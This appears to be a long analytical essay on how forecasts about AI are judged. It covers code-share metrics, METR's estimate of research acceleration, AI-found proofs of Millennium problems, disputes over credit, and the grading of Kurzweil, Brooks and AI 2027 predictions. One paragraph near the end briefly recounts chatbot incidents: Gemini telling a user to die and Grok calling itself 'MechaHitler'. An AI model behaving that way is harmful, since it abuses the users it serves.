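Counting total lines instead of shares doesn't solve the problem. *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI increased their output about fourfold, which the company also thinks was somewhat too high.

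Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to use the eightfold figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers are. The answer depends on how much other work each piece of code requires, such as deciding what to try next. A commenter on his post pointed out that if people used to spend half their time on that other work, and every line still needs as much of it, even instant coding can only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that AI is doing some of the other work too, or that many of the new lines needed very little thought.

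By the third quarter the average had risen to more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the filing that Europa Press describes. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, the remaining 10% would be more than 4.5 times as much code as an engineer contributed in total in 2024. Engineers are surely not typing that much more, so the remainder probably includes lines that other software generated and lines by Claude that the records missed, as Anthropic says of its earlier figure. The 10% is therefore a poor measure of the work people still do.

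Other units give much lower figures for the same company at about the same time. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). This percentage is much closer to a share of the work than a line count is, but it still depends on how someone defines leading a piece of work.

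METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress instead. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The main result, as Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

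A doubling in the pace of research is a big change, but it is far smaller than a 45-fold increase. The two figures needn't match, since progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take to run. Their baselines also differ. The line count starts from 2024, while METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, a forecast that AI would double the pace of Anthropic's research would have been far more informative than one about who writes the code.

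## Who gets the credit, and what counts as solved

Someone judging a forecast that AI will solve a famous mathematical problem has to decide how much of the work AI must do and when the problem counts as solved. This is true even though a proof is either right or wrong, which makes these forecasts look easier to judge than forecasts about lines of code.

The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI), the private foundation that offers the Millennium Prizes, named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Six remained when forecasters began predicting what AI would do, because Grigori Perelman had already solved the Poincaré conjecture. AI then produced proofs for two of the six in the autumn of 2026, so several wordings of nearly the same prediction can be checked against the same two events.

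### Five wordings and their forecasts

Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* counts a solution regardless of who finds it. On the same site, isinlor (2020) asked specifically about AI in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal.

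The LEAP panel considered a much looser version, in which AI systems "solve or substantially assist in solving" a problem by 2040 (white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* lets people prompt the model, but requires either a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that CMI has officially accepted.

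| Prediction | Who has to solve it | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another problem solved before 2028 | Anyone | 58% | January 2025 |
| Next problem solved by AI | AI | 38% | November 2025 |
| AI solves or substantially assists by 2040 | AI, or people with a lot of help from it | 60% (median expert) | 2025 |
| AI operating independently, with a journal paper | AI alone | Median of December 2035 | June 2026 |
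| AI solves one before 2030, with a paper or CMI's acceptance | AI that people may prompt | – | – |

Anyone who thinks an independent AI proof is likely by 2040 should think an AI-assisted one at least as likely. The forecasts for the two were about equal, although an AI-assisted proof is far easier. Metaculus forecasters gave an independent proof a 50% chance by December 2035 and 75% by August 2045, and linear interpolation gives about 60% by the start of 2040. LEAP's experts gave an AI-assisted proof 60%. The 17 Metaculus forecasters probably expected faster progress than LEAP's 339 experts, which would have cancelled out the effect of the wording.

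Even forecasts of nearly the same event disagreed. A companion question listed beside isinlor's asked when the next problem would be solved, by anyone. In November 2025 its forecasters gave a 25% chance of this happening before October 2028, although the forecast on the earlier question had been 58% for a solution before 2028. The people and dates changed along with the wording, so the verdicts are a better test of wording than the forecasts, since every wording is judged against the same two proofs.

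### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company's staff heard rumours that other people had solved two Millennium problems. They had just begun training a new model that did unusually well at mathematics, so they used it to run groups of AI agents on all the open problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

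Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of around 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

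### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written.

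A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs had accepted the proof, including some that come with proofs of their own reliability. Sutherland's log from the first day, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), shows that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

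The communities also compared the theorem at the end of the code with the standard Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. This comparison mattered as much as checking the steps, because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement wouldn't have settled the problem.

Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. In November 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, and Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Both dates look far too late under any reasonable meaning of "solved".

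### Verdicts on the two proofs

The table goes by the wording of each prediction as given above, which is what people tend to quote. Fine print can be stricter.

| Prediction | Navier–Stokes | Riemann |
|---|---|---|
| Another problem solved before 2028 | Yes, unless "solved" means winning the prize | Yes, with the same exception |
| Next problem solved by AI | Yes | Irrelevant if Navier–Stokes came first |
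| AI solves or substantially assists by 2040 | Yes | Yes |
| AI operating independently, with a journal paper | Not yet, and independence is debatable | No, because Alpöge guided the work |
| AI solves one before 2030, with a paper or CMI's acceptance | Not yet | Not yet, and AI's share is debatable |

The exception in the first row comes from the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). CMI pays only if a suitable outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since publication, mathematicians worldwide generally accept it, and it answers the official description of the problem. Nobody had published either proof before September 2026, so neither can win a prize before September 2028 unless CMI changes its rules. If a judge waits for the prize before counting a problem as solved, the answer to "before 2028" is therefore already no.

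Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Their Brier score is 0.81 if the Riemann proof counts as a solution and 0.01 if only the award of a prize does.

The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) has been more welcoming in its public statements than in its timetable. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but added that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof would be arduous.

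CMI's own list of problems was slower to change. In November it showed Navier–Stokes as "Active" and Riemann as "Unsolved", according to 科学なるほど新聞's Japanese explainer *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (roughly, "What are the Millennium Prize Problems?"). A judge using that list would have concluded that neither had been solved.

CMI has a real reason to wait, because it wants broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and so far the Riemann proof offers very little of that. Alpöge's short outline of the argument doesn't make sense to experts, one of whom told *Quanta Magazine* that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. But most of these forecasts were about what AI can do, and a computer check tests that much more directly than seeing how quickly mathematicians can follow the argument.

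### "Next", and how CMI accepts solutions

isinlor's question is about the *next* problem, so only one of the two proofs can decide it. Going by the dates of the announcements, that is Navier–Stokes, and AI solved it. Going by journal publication, it could still be either, or another problem altogether.

There may be a third candidate. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, and Masullo had the complete argument before 5 September, a judge who dates a solution from its discovery would have to say that the next problem solved was Riemann and that a person solved it. Few people reading "Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?" would expect the answer to depend on when somebody finished an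 unpublished draft.

The LEAP row needs less interpretation. In both cases AI either solved the problem or gave substantial help, and the 2040 deadline leaves time for journal publication and CMI recognition if a judge requires them.

One of the Manifold market's two routes to "yes" requires a submission that the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) has officially accepted, but CMI accepts no submissions. It waits for mathematicians to publish and discuss a solution, then decides whether to examine it. If a judge generously takes the clause to mean that CMI has recognised the proof, somebody must publish the proof by the end of 2027 for the two years to pass in time. The more realistic route is a peer-reviewed paper, which must also demonstrate that an AI system generated the proof. That should be straightforward for Navier–Stokes, but a paper on Riemann would have to show how much of the argument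 was Claude's.

OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, but this has little bearing on whether the problem is solved. Perelman put his proof online and turned the money down when CMI offered it more than seven years later. The rules also provide only for awarding prizes to people. A forecast that an AI system would *win* a Millennium Prize could therefore fail even if AI solved all six problems.

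### Which Navier–Stokes problem the agents solved

CMI's official description of the problem contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps flowing smoothly, either in unlimited space or in a pattern that repeats in every direction. Statements C and D say that the flow can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force on the fluid.

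OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents, and the successful proof establishes C and D. In the proof, a force acts on a fluid that starts at rest and drives it into an ever faster, thinner vortex. Without the force, the fluid would stay at rest, so the example has no bearing on A or B.

Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the problem as a yes-or-no question about whether the equations always have smooth solutions. The agents answered the question at that coarse grain. But a forecaster who meant a fluid with no external force acting on it could fairly say in September that the question was still open.

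That changed in November, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the day of the Riemann announcement. Tao called it an "unforced" singularity, meaning a breakdown with no outside force, in the title of his post about that day's results, which is cited in The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026). A singularity of this kind directly contradicts A or B.

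The September proof is enough under CMI's description, and OpenAI's agents get the credit. Under the narrower reading, the credit goes to two mathematicians who had worked with AI for about a year. The independent-AI question could therefore be judged differently depending on which fluid the forecaster had in mind.

### Two meanings of "independently"

"Operating independently" most naturally means that nobody steers the AI. But when mathematicians say that someone proved a theorem independently, they usually mean that the person didn't know about someone else's proof. The Navier–Stokes result is open to challenge under both meanings.

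Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the agents "autonomous" and says in the same sentence that mathematicians at OpenAI directed them. Staff chose the problems and the versions to try. They moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

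According to OpenAI, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the mathematical ideas in them came from AI. A doctoral student still gets the credit for a proof if a supervisor suggests the problem, points out which approaches look best and passes on colleagues' results, but few people would say the student had worked independently. "Solved by AI" therefore seems right and "operating independently" seems doubtful, although a lenient judge could treat the staff's role as management rather than mathematics.

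The other meaning came up in a dispute over credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related problems with Claude and Codex, and in August they proved that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force is applied. They built on a method by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Scientific American explains. The rumour that prompted OpenAI to act was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, and was partly wrong because they hadn't solved Navier–Stokes.

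Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that the company said the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer the question about training. OpenAI says in its published account that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It considers it unlikely, but possible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

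OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Outsiders with the expertise can compare the proofs, but they can't check what the model learned in training. A forecast that depends on this meaning of "independently" may never get a reliable verdict, because nearly everything such a model knows about fluids comes from people's work.

The first meaning is more practical, and the dispute hardly matters under it. Staff steered the agents even if the model never saw Buckmaster's drafts. If training on the drafts did help, that wouldn't show that anybody was steering the agents.

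### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Accounts of who did the work on Riemann vary a lot. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge on "this achievement" and don't mention Claude. Williams's headline credits an Anthropic mathematician, while *The Innovation Insights* calls the proof "AI-assisted". Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the programs that checked the proof, calls it "AI-written" in *Riemann con leche*.

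All of these can be true, because Claude could have written nearly all of the 17 million lines while Alpöge decided what to try. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that the two of them worked together for months and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine judges that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. The verdict on the independent version is therefore "no", even if a journal publishes the proof.

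Author lists are an unreliable way to settle such cases because companies follow different customs. OpenAI signs its mathematical results with only the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, says that credit should go only to humans. A rule based on author lists could credit people for DeepMind's proof but not for OpenAI's, even if the two companies' agents did the same work.

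The looser wording has the opposite weakness, because almost everything may soon qualify. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and the true share is probably higher. "Substantially assist" still requires more than tidying up the prose, but as AI becomes a normal part of mathematical work, someone will have to define how much more is required.

### The Erdős problems GPT-5 looked up

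In October 2025, a year before these proofs, the ambiguity of the word "solved" embarrassed OpenAI. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with the answer. GPT-5 had found real solutions, but in papers that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post.

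A judge who relied on the website's labels would count a forecast that AI would "resolve ten open Erdős problems" as correct, because ten entries could now change from open to solved as a result of GPT-5's work. The forecast would be wrong if the judge required AI to work out something that mathematicians hadn't already published. Finding a forgotten paper that uses different terminology is useful and can be difficult, but it is a different ability from proving a theorem.

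Computer checking wouldn't have caught the mistake, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. This hardly matters for the Millennium problems, which so many people watch that a plausible solution would be, as the Clay Mathematics Institute puts it, "effectively unmissable". The risk grows as a list gets longer and its problems more obscure.

### Counting solved problems

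By late 2026 AI had solved so many problems that people started counting them. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a batch of AI-generated results on a single day. Williams counts 706 significant results in the batch. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems out of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI's model tried. OpenAI classified 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as settled only in special cases.

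| What someone counts | Resolved | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release, including partial results | 372 | About 4,000 attempted | 9% |
| The same release, full solutions only | About 234 | About 4,000 attempted | 6% |
| The same release, problems on an AI-ranked list | 90 | 500 | 18% |
| Most-discussed problems, six months of results | 32 | 100 | 32% |

The first three rows describe the same day's work by the same model. The last row covers half a year and includes results from other companies, so it isn't evidence that AI does better on famous problems. Companies also have good reason to try famous problems first, because solving them attracts more attention.

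Ranking problems by mentions favours those with well-known names and those that mathematicians use as a starting point for other work. Hundreds of papers explore what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and each one adds to its count. Mentions of an equally hard problem without a standard name would be difficult to count.

Related problems can also inflate the total. For example, the Riemann hypothesis implies the weaker Lindelöf hypothesis, so if a list includes both, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis resolves two entries. Similarly, the generalised Riemann hypothesis extends the original to a whole family of functions, so a proof of the general version would also resolve the original.

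djbinder is interested in problems solved "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance", which is close to LEAP's wording. A count of only what AI has done on its own would leave out the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous entry. About a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems are counterexamples, which should not count towards a forecast that AI would *prove* a certain number of conjectures.

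The comparison with earlier decades may also make AI look better than it should. Researchers stop writing about a problem as open once somebody solves it, so a problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions in papers than one that lasted until 2026. Unless the ranking corrects for this, it will leave out some problems that people solved early in the period.

These choices could easily change the figure of 32, but they are unlikely to change the conclusion that problems are now being resolved much faster. At most 31 were resolved in the earlier 34 years, which is less than one a year, while 32 were resolved in the recent six months, a rate of 64 a year. Even if the fair count were half as large for the recent period and twice as large for the earlier one, mathematicians and AI would still be resolving these problems at least 17 times as fast as before.

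## How a track record depends on the way predictions are counted

A track record, like a list of solved theorems, depends on how its items are counted. A forecaster who has made one right prediction and one wrong one scores 50%. If someone splits the right prediction into five parts and counts each of them, the score rises to five out of six, or 83%. Splitting the wrong prediction into five parts instead lowers the score to one out of six, or 17%.

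More generally, suppose a forecaster has r right predictions and w wrong ones, and a judge splits each right one into a parts and each wrong one into b parts. The score is then:

a × r / (a × r + b × w)

If a and b are equal, they cancel out, so splitting all the predictions equally finely doesn't change the score. The score can change when a judge splits one kind more finely than the other, which can happen by accident if the forecaster wrote more about some subjects than others.

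Splitting one forecast into several can also make a record look longer than it is. A commenter under Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) pointed out that a forecast of faster computers could count as one prediction or as several, such as one for laptops and one for supercomputers. Somebody could even make 1,000 predictions about computer performance in 1,000 consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would come true or fail together.

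A prediction with several parts may also be partly true, and then the score depends on how much credit the judge gives. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% if they get half, and 67% if they get full credit.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil filled his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. People have since graded the 2009 set at least four times, each time with a different number of predictions.

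| Who graded | Number of predictions | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Volunteers on the site Youtopia | 171 | 30% |

The first row comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which lists 89 predictions as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) found 39 more predictions in the same book. Of the full set, he counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. If he kept his earlier verdicts, only 25 of the 39 additions (64%) were entirely or essentially correct, so dividing the book more finely lowered his score even when he did the grading himself.

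Armstrong divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*'s companion post on methods. One volunteer rated all 172 and so made nearly a third of the 531 ratings, but giving every volunteer equal weight made very little difference to the results.

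Under the instructions, volunteers had to decide what someone in 1999 would have understood by words like "routinely", and couldn't give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. But they counted a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. They also had to judge each statement separately and ignore how obvious it was, so "computers will get faster" counted as a full success.

The Youtopia volunteers didn't receive the instruction about neighbours. If a reader counts one failed statement against the related statements around it, a single miss is recorded as several. This may have contributed to the volunteers' lower score, though they were also different people.

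### How much of the gap comes from splitting

Kurzweil counted 86% of his predictions as correct, while Armstrong's volunteers counted 42%. One possible reason for the gap is that Kurzweil counted some compound predictions as right when only part of each was true, whereas Armstrong divided them more finely, so the false parts counted separately. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but the totals limit how large it could be.

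Armstrong counted 25 more statements than Kurzweil counted predictions. Suppose all 25 were false parts of predictions that Kurzweil had counted as right. That would still leave 127 true statements out of 172, or 74%. Splitting predictions into statements would then explain about 13 points of the 44-point gap, and the other 31 would have to come from people reaching different verdicts on the same claims. This assumes that Armstrong rarely merged predictions that Kurzweil had kept apart. The 17 predictions that Kurzweil called partially correct don't explain the gap, because he had already left them out of his 86%.

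Lateness probably explains little of it too. By "essentially correct", Kurzweil mostly meant that something was a year or two late, and Armstrong's two years of grace would have covered some of those cases. Kurzweil would accept longer delays. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. If one passed in 2033, he writes, Kapor would win the money but Kurzweil's vision would still be "essentially correct".

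Most of the gap probably comes from how people interpreted the words. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carry phones in their pockets and wear iPods on their sleeves. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He counted the separate cores inside a processor toward his prediction that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies.

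The volunteers' standard seems fairer, because someone reading in 1999 about computers embedded in jewellery would not have pictured a phone in a jacket pocket. But Kurzweil's complaint about critics who choose which predictions to discuss is reasonable. One critic listed three successes and five failures, a score of 38%, and left out well over 100 other predictions.

People disagree about how to count a compound prediction even when it is easy to spot. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, then wondered in the comments why they were counted separately. Another commenter answered that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so a judge should count both. A third thought the remark about local roads only clarified the first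 claim and added almost no information.

I would side with the third commenter if the aim is to measure foresight, because hardly anyone in 1999 expected intelligent local roads by 2009. But that requires judging how surprising a statement was at the time. Armstrong had told his volunteers to ignore surprise, with good reason, because people judge it badly in hindsight.

### The predictions for 2019

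In 2020, Armstrong organised a second assessment, of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), these did considerably worse than his predictions for 2009, and more than half were strongly wrong.

Part of the drop may come from a stricter deadline. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a prediction counted as true if it was true in 2019, without the two extra years that the earlier set had. A commenter noticed that several software predictions, such as speech recognition and translation apps, had come true only in the previous few years, so a slightly earlier deadline would have made the record look even worse.

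Under the instructions, a forecaster can also lose credit for a finer description. A forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false because of the date, but the same forecast for "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. A forecaster who wanted a good score would choose the vaguer date, although the precise one is more useful to anyone planning for a pandemic.

Armstrong later published *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, a table showing each prediction's average rating, how much the ratings varied and how often people couldn't decide. Readers who dislike how he divided the book can use it to regroup the predictions and work out their own totals.

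### Rodney Brooks's dates

The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided some of these problems by attaching dates to the predictions he published on 1 January 2018. He predicted that each event would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. He grades the predictions every January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall.

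Later that year, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more dates early because he considered the outcomes certain. Six were "no earlier than" dates, and all six held. The seventh, a "by" date, failed. Nineteen predictions remained open, including five "not in my lifetime" predictions.

A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks predicted that robots able to help elderly people wash and get out of bed would arrive no earlier than 2028. He counts this as right, but says the real date is much further away. It will count as right whether such robots arrive in 2028 or 2060. He also expects to mark his dates for people on Mars as "not wrong", although he now considers them wildly optimistic.

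Brooks predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. If this is split into two predictions, one is right and one is wrong, but it is wrong if counted as a single prediction that the flights would begin between 2022 and 2026.

Brooks's most debatable prediction is about driverless taxis. In 2018 he wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and Waymo already appears to offer one. Brooks replies that Waymo has staff who can send its cars instructions remotely, and gig workers who shut doors passengers leave open. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements like this, which look like the predicted one but, in his view, aren't what companies had promised.

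The distinction is real, and he would be right to insist on it if he had spelled it out in 2018. But he doesn't apply it consistently. He decided to count Waymo's remotely assisted cars when judging a related prediction, that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. That was generous, since it made the prediction easier to refute. But by the same looser standard, the 2032 prediction has already failed.

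### How fast reality is moving compared with AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) grades the group's own *AI 2027* scenario on speed as well as on whether events happened. A measure scores 1 if it is advancing as fast as predicted and 0.5 if it is advancing half as fast. The paper put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on how the authors grouped their 15 numerical predictions. Seven were about computing power, which was growing mostly on schedule. The authors averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave a figure between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

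Suppose, in a simplified case, that seven of 15 predictions concern computing power, which is exactly on pace, and the other eight fall into four categories that are all moving at half the predicted speed. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives an average of 73% of the predicted pace. Weighting the five categories equally gives 60%, because computing power then makes up only a fifth of the average instead of nearly half.

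The authors prefer categories because they think computing power tells them less about AI progress than measures of ability do. That is a sensible reason, and they published both results. The choice still has large consequences. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, it would happen between about May 2027 and July 2028. (Both ranges leave out the authors' adjustment for slower growth in computing power.)

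Individual measures can be ambiguous too. The 80% time horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. Someone judging the forecast by what readers saw would use the lower figure.

Their most contested verdict was about behaviour. The scenario predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically and Google's Gemini told a user to die. A footnote excluded cases where users had encouraged the AI. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own. The authors called this a potential counterexample but did not decide how much it should count.

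A more favorable review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found at the end of September 2025 that the predictions for mid-2025 were "substantially vindicated" and only about a month late. The scenario had come out in early April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six months. The same result can be described as 83% of the predicted pace, which sounds less impressive.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their predictions again in August. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They had also removed some older predictions about test scores and computing power, and split their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research into separate figures for public and internal models. The rise from 65% therefore doesn't by itself show that AI progress had sped up.

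That estimate of research speed had been among the worst results in both gradings, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. AI Futures Project acknowledged in a comment that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario, which would raise the average instead of lowering it.

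### Twelve predictions about 2025

Kurzweil, Brooks and *AI 2027* each had a fixed list of predictions to grade. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, instead collects forecasts by many people and grades 12 that were about 2025. One was correct, one partially correct, and ten false to some degree, including Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code.

The review describes its collection of predictions as a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress, so its 8% success rate can't be applied to AI forecasters in general. The ten failures also erred in different directions. Jessica Taylor underestimated AI's progress when she expected it to keep failing at a kind of word puzzle that people find easy.

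The one correct forecast was Marcus's, that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. A reviewer could have split this into ten forecasts, each saying that AI would fail at a particular task. At least seven of them would have been right, raising the overall score from one in 12 to at least seven in 21, or a third. Marcus hadn't predicted failure on every task, since his wording allowed for four successes, but people often split forecasts this way.

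The hardest item to grade was Elon Musk's statement that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. The review calls it mostly false but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. A judge who split "smarter" into separate subjects would find some where AI beat nearly everyone and others where it lost to children, so the score would depend on how many of each the judge listed.

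### Miller's weather

Judges can't avoid these problems by agreeing on a list of simple, independent facts and counting how many each forecaster got right. The philosopher David Miller showed this in the 1970s, in response to attempts to define how close a false theory is to the truth.

Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, rainy and windy, so it has one error. Theory B is that it is cold, dry and still, so it has three. A seems much closer to the truth.

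We can also describe the same weather with two new words. A day is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. A day is "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory A | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Theory B | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

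Someone who describes the weather as hot or not, Minnesotan or not, and Arizonan or not will find three errors in theory A and only one in theory B. Both vocabularies can express exactly the same facts, and each can be used to define the other. A speaker who grew up with "Minnesotan" could define a rainy day as one that is hot if and only if it is Minnesotan. The new words may look more complicated only because their definitions here use the old ones.

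The usual reply is that some vocabularies are more natural than others. Rainy days share many features, such as clouds and wet ground. A hot, wet day and a cold, dry one share almost nothing, even though both count as Minnesotan. Knowing that it will rain also helps people predict other things, such as floods. This reply is convincing for weather, although philosophers still disagree about what makes a word natural.

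Suppose that in 2030 AI can prepare tax returns reliably, firms use it to do so, and tax authorities accept the results. Forecaster A had predicted that AI would be unreliable but that firms would use it and authorities would accept the results anyway. Forecaster B had predicted that AI would be unreliable, that firms wouldn't use it and that authorities wouldn't accept the results. If each prediction is counted separately, A made one error and B made three.

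An economist might instead ask whether AI is reliable, whether firms' use of it matches its reliability, and whether the rules match its reliability. On those questions, A made three errors and B made one. "Firms use AI when it works and avoid it when it doesn't" has the same logical form as "Minnesotan", but it is a natural thing to forecast.

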